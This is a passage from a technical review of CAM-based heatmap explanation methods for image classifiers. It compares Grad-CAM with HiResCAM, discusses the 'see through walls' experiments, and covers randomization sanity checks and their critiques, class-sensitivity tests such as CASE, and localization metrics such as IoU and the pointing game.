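$$S^c_{ij} - H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \left( \alpha^c_k - w^c_{kij} \right) A^k_{ij}$$

A channel distorts the heatmap at a cell if its filter responded there and its weight for that cell differs from its average weight across all cells. Distortions from different channels may add up or cancel out.

HiResCAM's guarantee holds only at the last convolutional layer, and it concerns the cells of that layer rather than the pixels beneath them. It also fails for networks with several fully connected layers, because the gradients there describe only small changes. For example, suppose the score is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$, where $a$ is the value of a cell. If $a$ is 2, the ReLU outputs 0, so the score is 1 and the gradient is zero. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM would both leave the cell dark, although setting $a$ to 0 would reduce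 the score from 1 to 0.

Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that produces class-specific maps with such a guarantee for every architecture. For sensitive applications, they recommend choosing a network that suits the explanation method, either one that works with CAM or one with a single fully connected layer, explained with HiResCAM.

HiResCAM has a weaker property that holds for every network: if a cell cannot affect the score, its gradients are zero, so its HiResCAM value is also zero. HiResCAM can still miss a cell that does affect the score. Grad-CAM can give a nonzero value even to a cell that cannot affect the score.

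### Distances on PASCAL VOC

Draelos and Carin tested how far the two methods diverge on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, which covers 20 kinds of object. They took a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet and replaced the final global average pooling with a new convolutional layer of 512 filters and one fully connected layer. After further training on 7,087 images, they computed heatmaps for the 1,449 validation images. They then measured the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, between each heatmap and the locations the model had used.

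| Class | Grad-CAM, DenseNet-121 variant | Grad-CAM, ResNet-34 variant |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 2.80 | 3.03 |
| Bird | 2.76 | 2.69 |
| Cat | 2.24 | 2.34 |
| Dog | 1.47 | 2.57 |
| Train | 1.12 | 1.56 |
| Person | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| Sofa | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Potted plant | 0.70 | 0.64 |

HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class, as the proof guarantees, because the true locations are the products of weights and feature maps, and HiResCAM computes those same products. Grad-CAM deviated from the true locations for all 20 classes in both networks. The size of the deviation is harder to interpret, because an L2 distance depends on the size of the grid and the scale of the maps. The distances can rank the classes, but they don't measure how often a reader would draw a wrong conclusion.

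In one photograph, the Grad-CAM map for "potted plant" suggested that the model had relied on the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the scene had contributed. Draelos and Carin also applied both methods to a model that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. For two lung findings, HiResCAM marked the lungs, but Grad-CAM marked the body wall and the heart. A radiologist who trusted the Grad-CAM map might have rejected a model that was using the correct part of the scan.

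More often, Grad-CAM highlighted a larger area. In a case that Draelos and Carin traced channel by channel, averaging the gradients gave more emphasis to feature maps that happened to cover more of the object. They suspect this is why Grad-CAM's maps did slightly better at outlining objects and why crowd workers usually found them more focused on the object. Neither comparison measures faithfulness.

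### Highlights in a part of the image that cannot matter

In a network with ordinary weights, almost every cell has some influence, so a highlight can only be more or less misplaced. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, removed this ambiguity by studying networks that cannot use part of the image.

Their theorem concerns an untrained network with one convolutional layer of $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling and a linear layer with a separate weight for each pooled cell. The weights for the lower half of the pooled maps are zero. All other weights, including those of the filters, come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any cell satisfies

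$$\mathbb{E}\left[L^c_{ij}\right] \;\geq\; \frac{V - 20}{\sqrt{V}} \, \sqrt{\frac{Z'}{16\pi}} \, \frac{\tau^2}{Z} \, \lVert m_{ij} \rVert_2$$

$Z$ and $Z'$ are the numbers of cells in a map before and after pooling, and $m_{ij}$ is the image patch that the filters cover at cell $(i,j)$. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black. It depends on the cell's position only through the patch, so the same patch gives the same bound in the half that affects the score and the half that does not.

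The proof follows Grad-CAM's steps. Max pooling passes each gradient back only to the cell that held the maximum, so the channel weight is the sum of the linear layer's weights for that map, divided by $Z$. Half of these weights are zero and the others are random, so the channel weight is normally distributed with mean 0. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map, including the lower half, by this weight. For given filters, the signed value at a cell is therefore also normal with mean 0, and its variance grows with the filters' squared responses at that cell. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the average is positive. The last step bounds the squared responses from below, which gives the 20.

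Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that at initialization Grad-CAM cannot distinguish cells the network uses from cells it doesn't. Their theorem does not support their stronger conclusion, that Grad-CAM highlights every part of the image with some activity. Before the ReLU, the value at an active cell is as likely to be negative as positive, so in any one network the cell has a one-half probability of being highlighted. They defend the single linear layer by noting that this design has been dominant since ResNet. But a ResNet averages each map before that layer, so the layer cannot give half of a map zero weight.

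Training might remove the problem, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained a modified VGG-16 on ImageNet. They removed its final max pooling, so that its last feature maps had 14 by 14 cells, and permanently set to zero the connections from the lower nine rows of cells to the first fully connected layer. They traced these cells back through the convolutions and found that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not affect any score. The network's top answer was still right for 66.5% of the validation images, compared with 71.5% without the zeroed connections.

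Each test image shows one animal in the upper part and another of the same class in the strip that cannot affect the model's output. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made 100 such images by joining two ImageNet photographs (STACK-MIX). They made another 100 with the image generator DALL·E 3, asking for one animal stacked on top of another (STACK-GEN). For each heatmap, they divided the L2 norm of the part inside the strip by the L2 norm of the whole map.

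| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is the square root of the strip's share of the heatmap's summed squares, not the share of the highlighted area that lies in the strip. A score of 22.7% therefore means that about 5% of the summed squares lie in the strip. The strip covers 24% of the image, so a uniformly bright heatmap would score 49%. Grad-CAM does clearly better than a uniform map, while Eigen-CAM, which derives its map from the activations without using the class, does slightly worse than a uniform map. Grad-CAM's scores varied a great deal between images, with a spread of 13.4 percentage points on STACK-MIX.

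Five other methods that give each feature map a single weight scored between 19.9% and 32.7% on STACK-MIX. Two of them, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, do not use gradients. This suggests that the cause is the single weight per map, however a method computes it.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to HiResCAM's perfect score. Its maps are blank from pixel row 89 downwards, which is 61% of the image, but only 24% of the image has no influence on the classifier's score. The pixels in between can affect the score through cells higher up, because each cell depends on an area much larger than the pixels directly beneath it. HiResCAM is right about the cells, but a user who assumes the enlarged map shows which pixels matter would wrongly dismiss more than a third of the image.

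The experiment's design is a worst case for Grad-CAM. Real networks rarely cut off a whole band of cells, and most photographs do not have a second animal of the same class in that band. The experiment shows that Grad-CAM can produce false highlights even for a trained and reasonably accurate network, but it does not measure how common they are elsewhere.

An earlier experiment by Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, reached the same result differently. They arranged four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, ran each through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own classification head. The top left and bottom right photographs showed the same class. The score of the top left head could not depend on the bottom right photograph, yet Grad-CAM marked both. Multiplying gradients by activations at the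 same layer, as HiResCAM does, marked only the top left photograph.

Rao and colleagues blame the averaging of gradients over the whole grid. In a ResNet, the gradients of a map are equal within the top left quarter and zero in the other three. Their average is a quarter of the value in the top left, and Grad-CAM multiplies the map by this average across all four photographs, which gives the same heatmap as a head connected to the whole grid. Rao and colleagues concede that typical networks do not have separate heads like these. On ordinary grids, where every photograph can influence every score, Grad-CAM and the product of gradients and activations placed their highlights about equally well at the last layer.

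### Networks to which the objection does not apply

This argument assumes that the later layers treat the cells of a map differently. Networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer, such as ResNet and DenseNet, treat all cells the same, so all gradients within a map are equal. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM then yields the same heatmap as CAM and Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM therefore has the same guarantee as HiResCAM at that layer for these widely used classifiers.

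Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree for an even larger group of networks. Let $a^k$ be the average of map $k$ and let the score be any differentiable function of these averages, $y^c = F(a^1, \dots, a^K)$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{1}{Z} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a^k}$$

which again does not depend on the cell. The layers after the pooling may therefore be as complicated as one likes. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) works out one such case, a network that represents an angle by its cosine and sine and applies a tanh function after the linear layer. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM still coincide there. If $F$ is not linear, however, their common map no longer splits the score exactly.

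| Layers after the feature maps | Grad-CAM and HiResCAM | Exact split of the score, apart from the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, one linear layer | identical | both |
| Global average pooling, nonlinear layers | identical | neither in general |
| One linear layer with a weight per cell | different | HiResCAM only |
| Several fully connected layers, no global pooling | different | neither in general |

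Thus, the only networks for which HiResCAM has a full guarantee and Grad-CAM does not are those that apply a single linear layer to unpooled maps. Few standard classifiers are built this way. Draelos and Carin had to remove the pooling from their ResNet and DenseNet before they could compare the two methods, so the distances they measured do not describe the standard versions of these networks. For VGG-16 and other networks with several fully connected layers, HiResCAM still has the advantage of never marking a disconnected cell.

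The algebra also helps to interpret comparisons that find no difference. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) applied both methods to a MobileNetV2 that classifies malware from pictures of its code. The heatmaps were so similar that the quantitative tests used only Grad-CAM. The paper attributes the similarity to the small grid of 7 by 7 cells, but the standard MobileNetV2 ends in global average pooling, which makes the maps equal on a grid of any size. Agreement on such a network is therefore not evidence that averaging is harmless in general.

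Some researchers design the network so that its heatmaps show the places it used. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) describes a CNN that assigns a fixed group of final feature maps to each class and uses their overall average as the class score. The gradients of that score are equal within the group and zero elsewhere, so the Grad-CAM map for a class is the average of its feature maps. The forward pass therefore produces the maps for all classes without a backward pass.

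### Conditions on the chosen layer

On pooled networks, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree only when they use the values that enter the pooling directly. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) states this condition. In its experiments on EfficientNets, which end in global average pooling, the two methods gave different results because the feature maps came from before the last activation function. The slope of that function varies with its input, so the gradients vary from cell to cell even though the pooling treats all cells alike.

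If Grad-CAM uses feature maps from before a ReLU, it can highlight cells that did not support the class. Suppose a filter counts against the class and has the value −3 at some cell before the ReLU. The ReLU turns this into 0, so the filter contributes nothing there. HiResCAM multiplies −3 by a gradient of zero and leaves the cell dark. Grad-CAM multiplies −3 by the map's average gradient, which is negative if the filter responded anywhere else, so the product is positive and the cell counts as evidence for the class. Selvaraju and colleagues avoid this by taking the maps after the ReLU, but a user who selects the convolutional layer itself in a software package may get the values before it.

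The objection also applies to earlier layers of a pooled network, because further convolutions lie between those layers and the pooling, and the gradients there generally differ from cell to cell.

### How much information averaging discards

Researchers continue to develop new methods to address the problems with averaging gradients. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) introduces ADAPT-CAM, partly because averaged gradients do not distinguish filters that respond to a specific local structure from filters with diffuse responses. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues go further and measure how much is lost by averaging.

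They write all gradients for a class as a matrix $G$ with one row per cell and one column per channel. Grad-CAM replaces every column with its average, which gives a matrix $W$ with identical rows. For a small change $\Delta A$ in the feature maps, the score changes by about $\langle G, \Delta A \rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries. The weights in $W$ predict $\langle W, \Delta A \rangle$ instead, and the error has an upper limit:

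$$\left| \langle G, \Delta A \rangle - \langle W, \Delta A \rangle \right| \leq \lVert G - W \rVert_F \, \lVert \Delta A \rVert_F$$

The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. HiResCAM uses $G$ itself, so its error is zero for small changes. Grad-CAM's error limit is zero only if the gradients are constant within every map.

In the four-cell example, the squared gradients add up to 16 + 4 + 4 = 24. The averages are 1 and 0, and the squared differences from them add up to 20, so averaging discards five sixths of the total. Any method that uses one spatial pattern for all channels, rescaled for each, would lose at least 8 of the 24. Grad-CAM loses more because it always uses a uniform pattern. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that a uniform pattern can never be better than the best single pattern and is usually worse.

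On real images, they found that the best single pattern captured only 30 to 35% of the summed squared gradients. Grad-CAM cannot do better, so it discarded at least 65% in the layers they examined. This figure measures the loss in the gradients, not the error in the heatmap, because large gradients at cells where the filters hardly responded count fully in the sum but barely appear in the heatmap.

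A more direct comparison removes pixels in order of their brightness in the heatmap and records how the class score falls. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues did this for 180 photographs from PASCAL VOC and 180 brain scans, and measured the average score during removal, where lower is better. On the photographs, the average was 0.341 for HiResCAM and 0.361 for Grad-CAM. On the brain scans, it was 0.442 for HiResCAM and 0.465 for Grad-CAM. When they restored pixels instead of removing them, HiResCAM did better by a similar margin on both sets. All four results favor HiResCAM, which is consistent with the objection, but a difference of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 is small. For these two networks, places the model didn't use seem to have been a minor part of most Grad-CAM heatmaps.

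## Whether the heatmap depends on the model and on the class

A heatmap that explains a classifier has to depend on the model and the class as well as the image. Replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers should change the heatmap, because the network no longer computes the same thing. Asking about "dog" instead of "cat" should also change it. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide to explanation methods for climate science, states both requirements. Researchers can test them without knowing the correct heatmap, which nobody knows for a real photograph.

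### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

An edge detector is an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that its output closely resembles the heatmaps of some explanation methods. A person may therefore be unable to tell by looking at a heatmap whether it depends on the model.

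"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes a test of whether a heatmap depends on the model, which compares heatmaps for the same image before and after a trained network's weights are replaced with random values. The cascading version of the test starts with the layer that outputs the class scores and works down to the first layer, producing a new heatmap at every stage. Another version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others as they were. The networks tested included Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, which was randomized in 17 steps, and small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

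In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it predicted the shuffled labels of more than 95% of them. Such a network can only memorize the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If its heatmaps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the heatmaps cannot explain how the content of an image relates to its label.

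Plain input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. With shuffled labels, Grad-CAM's highlights became more scattered. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their pictures did not change, no matter how many layers were random. For one network, which estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, the guided backpropagation picture from the trained network was practically indistinguishable from the one for a network with completely random weights.

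Adebayo and colleagues did not rely on their eyes alone. One of their measures was the rank correlation between the two heatmaps. Another was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps $A$ and $B$ in small windows:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A, B) = \frac{c_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \cdot \frac{c_2 + 2\,s_{AB}}{c_2 + s_A^2 + s_B^2}$$

Here $m$ is the mean in a window, $s^2$ is the variance, $s_{AB}$ is the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. The score is 1 for identical maps and about 0 for unrelated noise.

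Grad-CAM did not do well by this measure, because its SSIM stayed high as the layers of Inception v3 became random, close to the values for the two methods that failed. This may be because the windows were only 5 pixels wide, and a Grad-CAM heatmap enlarged from a small grid hardly varies over that distance. The variances and the covariance in the formula are then small compared with $c_2$, so the second fraction is close to 1 whatever the two maps show. Where both maps are dark, the first fraction is also close to 1. So the conclusion that Grad-CAM passed must rest on other evidence, such as the visible change in its heatmaps.

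### Why Guided Grad-CAM fails although Grad-CAM passes

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM heatmap by the guided backpropagation picture. Most pixels of that picture are close to zero, and the rest trace edges. A pixel that is zero in the picture is also zero in the product, whatever its value in the heatmap.

For example, in a row of six pixels, randomizing the network might change the heatmap completely but leave the guided backpropagation picture unchanged.

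| | Trained network | Randomized network |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0, 8, 0, 6, 0, 7 | 0, 8, 0, 6, 0, 7 |
| Product | 0, 8, 0, 3, 0, 1.4 | 0, 3.2, 0, 6, 0, 4.9 |

The rank correlation is −0.5 between the two heatmaps but 0.81 between the two products. The edges stay in the same places and only their brightness changes. An edge would disappear only where the new heatmap is exactly zero.

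Other methods that multiply by something unrelated to the weights have the same problem. Integrated gradients, for instance, averages the gradients along a path from a baseline to the image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the baseline. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed it with and without the multiplication while they randomized an Inception network. Without the multiplication, the SSIM between the original and the randomized heatmap was about half as high. They advise users to compare both versions. The equivalent for Guided Grad-CAM is to look at the coarse heatmap by itself.

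An explanation must pass the randomization tests to be useful, but passing them is far from sufficient. A program that ignored the network and drew random noise would pass every time. The tests would also fail to detect Grad-CAM's highlights on cells that cannot affect the score, because they move when the weights change, just as correct highlights do.

### Objections to the test

The tests treat a similar heatmap from a random network as evidence against the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the similarity may come from the task instead. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network responds to the digit, and the correct heatmap for a trained network also marks it. The two heatmaps can then agree even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the model. The same may happen with ImageNet photographs, which often show a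 single centred object.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image than a random one. In one, they paired small ImageNet pictures from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the picture from the first group. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation maps marked only the espresso, while those of a random ResNet-18 marked both pictures. In another task, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and its maps again clearly differed from those of a random network.

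These experiments show that guided backpropagation can depend on the model. On ordinary photographs, though, its pictures look the same with and without training, which makes them useless there, whatever the reason. Yona and Greenfeld compared only plain and guided backpropagation, so their results do not bear directly on Grad-CAM. Their argument suggests that Grad-CAM passing the test is stronger evidence than it seems, since its heatmaps changed even on tasks that favour similar heatmaps with and without training.

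Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation does worse than plain gradients in tests that randomize the network's weights. But when they blurred the regions each method rated highest and measured how much the network's confidence fell, guided backpropagation did clearly better on all three CNNs they tried.

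Binder and colleagues trace part of the contradiction to the similarity measure. In the SSIM formula, a covariance of zero makes the second fraction very small, and noise has a covariance of about zero with any other map. They prove that, among maps with given means and no negative covariance, uncorrelated noise has the lowest expected SSIM. Plain gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so some of their success in the test may come from being noisy.

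The other part concerns what remains when only the top layers are random:

- If the lower layers do not respond to some part of the image, no layer above them can respond to it either. A faithful heatmap should be dark there both before and after.
- In a ResNet, skip connections carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still strongly correlated.
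- Strong activations tend to dominate the output even when the weights above them are random. If one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another of the same size, the formula of Binder and colleagues gives a probability of about 3% that the weaker group contributes more.

Binder and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but the third effect is easy to calculate for a network that ends in global average pooling and a linear layer. Suppose the new channel weights are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. The feature maps lie below the randomized layer and stay the same. By the same reasoning as for the untrained networks of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the average heatmap value at a cell over many randomizations is

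$$\mathbb{E}\left[L^c_{ij}\right] = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \sqrt{\sum_k \left(A^k_{ij}\right)^2}$$

On average, the heatmap of a network with a random last layer is brightest where the filters respond most strongly, which is often on the object. It should therefore look somewhat like the original heatmap, and a method that produces less similar heatmaps is not necessarily better.

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the model's parameters. They conclude that the test can only show whether a method passes or fails, and should not be used to rank the methods that pass. Their arguments about the layers not yet randomized no longer apply once every layer is random. Guided backpropagation pictures of the bone X-ray looked the same even then, so the method still fails the test on that network.

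### Later versions of the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revises the test in two ways. The first, Smooth MPRT ("model parameter randomisation test"), averages the heatmaps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomizes the layers from the bottom up. This reduces the advantage of noisy methods. On VGG-16, the largest difference in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34.

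The second, Efficient MPRT, randomizes the whole network at once and does not compare the two heatmaps directly. It measures how much more complex the heatmap $e$ becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is the heatmap of the random network and $\xi$ is the entropy of the histogram of its values, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many levels. A faithful method should have a positive $q$, because a random network contains no clear evidence for the heatmap to highlight. But a histogram doesn't include the positions of the values, so if randomization moved a Grad-CAM highlight from the cat to the dog without altering its shape, $q$ would be zero even though the heatmap highlighted a different animal.

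The revised tests make the original conclusions less clear. The output of every method Hedström and colleagues tried, including guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, changed to some degree, so all of them passed if the result is simply pass or fail. Guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients in Efficient MPRT, the reverse of the 2018 order. In some settings, Grad-CAM ranked slightly below an attribution made of random numbers. Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests themselves on whether their results stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. On ImageNet, the original test and both revisions scored between 0.52 and 0.71, where 1 is perfect. Grad-CAM's rank in any of these tests is therefore weak evidence for or against it.

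The order of randomization also matters. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested another explanation method with Quantus, a software library that offers all three orders. Randomizing only the fourth layer produced a map with a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original. At the same layer, the correlation was 0.02 in the top-down test and −0.18 in the bottom-up test, both of which also randomized other layers.

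Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* that the outcome of a randomization test can also depend more on the network than on the explanation method. With guided backpropagation, the maps for the detector EfficientDet-D0 changed greatly under randomization, while those for Faster R-CNN developed a checkerboard pattern that kept the SSIM high. Guided backpropagation removes negative gradients at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method reduces to the plain gradient. Padmanabhan and colleagues also checked whether the range of values changed before normalization. Few other tests do this, although a heatmap can keep its shape while its values shrink to nearly zero.

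### A dog in the picture of an "airliner"

The same gap affects a test of whether heatmaps depend on the class. The test uses the altered photograph of a cat and a dog that VGG-16 classified as an airliner. The table gives the probabilities Selvaraju and colleagues reported for the photograph before and after the alteration.

| Class | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Boxer | 0.4 | $1.1 \times 10^{-20}$ |
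| Tiger cat | 0.2 | $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$ |
| Airliner | not reported | 0.9999 |

The Grad-CAM heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues interpreted this as robustness to adversarial noise (alterations designed to fool a network).

On a less favourable reading, the test shows only that normalization hides how low the class score was. The boxer heatmap would look the same if the evidence for "boxer" were a thousand times weaker.

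Which reading is right depends on how the class scores changed. Under softmax, a probability of $1.1 \times 10^{-20}$ means that the boxer score was about 46 below the airliner score. The alteration may have greatly raised the airliner score and left the boxer score almost unchanged. The network would then still have found its usual evidence for "boxer", and the heatmap would correctly show what raised that score. Alternatively, the alteration may have lowered the boxer score, in which case a bright heatmap is misleading. Probabilities cannot distinguish these cases because they depend only on the differences between scores. The class scores and the range of the heatmap before normalization would distinguish them.

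Selvaraju and colleagues used this kind of information in another experiment, which tested whether the brightest point of a heatmap falls on the named object. They let the method reject a class as absent if the heatmap's maximum was below a threshold.

Even on the favourable reading, "robust" refers only to localization. The boxer heatmap highlights the dog, but it doesn't show that the network has mistaken the picture for an airliner, or why. To explain the error, a user would need the heatmap for "airliner" or for the difference between the two scores.

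### Nearly identical heatmaps for competing classes

A photograph with a cat and a dog in different corners is an easy case for Grad-CAM. But in practice, people often want to know why a network predicted one label rather than a close alternative, and both labels may refer to the same object.

The Random Logit test is one test of whether a heatmap depends on the class. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applied it to satellite and aerial images. The test computes the SSIM between the heatmap for the correct class and the heatmap for another class, and a lower value is better. Smooth maps tend to have a high SSIM, so Grad-CAM may score poorly for reasons unrelated to the class.

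*CASE* uses a simpler measure. It makes one heatmap for the network's top class and one for the runner-up, takes the brightest 5% of pixels in each, and calculates the share of these pixels that the two have in common. Two unrelated selections of this size would share 5% on average. A method passes if a statistical test shows that its median overlap is below 50%, which is a lenient threshold. The paper tests each network on 1,000 random validation images, minus any it misclassified.

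The table gives the p-values on ImageNet for Grad-CAM and for the method that *CASE* proposes. A value below 0.05 is a pass.

| Network and layer | Grad-CAM | CASE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | below 0.0001 |
| VGG-19 | 1 | below 0.0001 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 0.87 | below 0.0001 |
| DenseNet-201, last convolution | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| DenseNet-201, final normalization layer | 1 | below 0.0001 |

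This test can only provide evidence that the overlap is small, so failing it does not by itself prove that the overlap is large. But a p-value of 1 means that the overlaps were mostly above the threshold, so for ResNet-50 and VGG-19 the two Grad-CAM heatmaps typically shared more than half of their brightest pixels. The result for ConvNeXt is less clear.

DenseNet is an exception when Grad-CAM uses the last convolution, but with the normalization layer, Grad-CAM failed as it did on ResNet and VGG. *CASE* attributes the good result to the last convolution, where fewer than 20 channels are active for a typical class, and suggests that these channels are highly specific. But that convolution outputs only 32 of the 1,920 channels that DenseNet-201 passes to its classifier, while the normalization layer covers all of them.

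Whether a large overlap is a fault depends on the picture. If a photograph shows a single shark and the two leading classes are "tiger shark" and "great white shark", the evidence for both is on the shark, and a faithful method should mark the shark for both classes. *CASE* does not separate such images from those where the evidence for the two classes lies in different places. The ResNet-50 heatmap is also coarse, with a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The brightest 5% of pixels cover an area of about two and a half cells, so they can hardly show that one class depends on the fin and the other on the stripes.

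Using the class score as the target may add to the overlap between heatmaps for different classes. If the scores of all classes share a large component, it dominates the heatmap for every class, even though it cancels out in the softmax.

The correction in *CASE* removes what a class has in common with its rivals. From the network's errors on a validation set, it finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target class $u$. It averages their gradients at the chosen layer into $\bar{\gamma}$ and subtracts from the target's gradient $\gamma_u$ the part that points in the same direction:

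$$\gamma_u^{\perp} = \gamma_u - \frac{\langle \gamma_u, \bar{\gamma} \rangle}{\lVert \bar{\gamma} \rVert^2 + \epsilon} \, \bar{\gamma}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The result takes the place of the ordinary gradient in the weighted sum of feature maps.

Suppose one channel responds to fur and another to a flat muzzle. Their gradients are 4 and 2 for "boxer", and on average 2 and 0 for the breeds the network confuses with it. The projection reduces the fur gradient to 0 and leaves the muzzle gradient at 2. Subtracting the average instead, as Finer-CAM subtracts the score of a similar class, would leave both gradients at 2.

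The example also shows a drawback of the correction. The corrected heatmap omits fur, which may have contributed more to the boxer score than the muzzle did. CASE shows what distinguishes "boxer" from similar breeds rather than what raised its score. If the target's gradient were almost parallel to the average, nothing would be left to show, but this happened in none of the 4,774 heatmaps checked in the paper.

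The new method in *CASE* was more sensitive to the class than Grad-CAM, but the pixels it highlighted were no more important to the prediction. When *CASE* removed the 5% of pixels that were brightest in the heatmap, the network's confidence fell by an average of 0.141 for the new method and 0.136 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, and by 0.132 and 0.133 on VGG-19. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant on any of the four networks.

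## How heatmaps are scored and why the scores disagree

The correct heatmap for a real photograph is unknown, so researchers score heatmaps with indirect measures. Some measures compare the heatmap with an outline of the object that a person has drawn. Others change the image according to the heatmap, run the network again and record how its output changes. The same heatmap can do well on one measure and badly on another.

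### Overlap with the object

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the highlighted region $H$ shares with the object $O$, divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap O|}{|H \cup O|}$$

If the highlighted region covers 30 cells, the object covers 20, and they share 15, the IoU is 15/35, or 0.43. A heatmap has no sharp edge, so the researcher must choose a brightness at which the highlighted region begins, and this choice affects the score.

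The ImageNet localization test requires both the predicted class and the box to be right. Selvaraju and colleagues drew the box around the largest connected region of the heatmap above 15% of its maximum, and the box counted as correct if its IoU with the annotated box was at least 0.5. The top-5 version requires only one success among the network's five most probable classes. The table gives the error rates, including those for c-MWP, an earlier method that passes a probability down through the layers, dividing it among competing neurons.

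| Network and method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% |
| VGG-16 rebuilt for CAM, CAM | 57.20% | 45.14% |
| VGG-16, input gradients | 61.12% | 51.46% |
| VGG-16, c-MWP | 70.92% | 63.04% |
| AlexNet, Grad-CAM | 68.3% | 56.6% |
| AlexNet, c-MWP | 92.6% | 89.2% |

These figures depend on the quality of both the classifier and the heatmap. The standard VGG-16 misclassified 30.38% of the images, and the version rebuilt for CAM misclassified 33.40%. Among the correctly classified images, Grad-CAM's box was right 62.5% of the time and CAM's 64.3%. Grad-CAM's narrow top-1 lead over CAM therefore comes from the lower classification error of the unmodified classifier.

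Selvaraju and colleagues also used heatmaps to train another network to outline objects. They used an existing algorithm that learns from rough location cues, called seeds, instead of hand-drawn outlines. On PASCAL VOC 2012, the trained network reached an IoU of 44.6% with CAM maps as seeds and 49.6% with Grad-CAM maps from a standard VGG-16. These scores measure the network's outlines, not the heatmaps. Training also expands the seeds and aligns them with object boundaries, so heatmaps that work better as seeds don't necessarily explain the classifier better.

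The pointing game uses only the brightest point of the heatmap, so it needs no brightness threshold. A point inside any annotated object of the class is a hit, and the score is hits divided by hits plus misses. The original version gives every method the correct label. Selvaraju and colleagues instead made maps for the network's top five predictions and let each method reject a class as absent if the brightest point was too weak. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30% on this version, which rewards recognizing absent classes as well as pointing at objects. Selvaraju and colleagues note that c-MWP highlights arbitrary regions for absent classes, which may account for part of the ten-point gap.

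### Why overlap cannot measure faithfulness

Draelos and Carin argue against using IoU to judge whether an explanation is correct. Using it this way assumes that the classifier relies on the object, but people use explanation methods because it might not. Drawing the correct region by hand doesn't solve the problem, because the person drawing it would already have to know what the network used.

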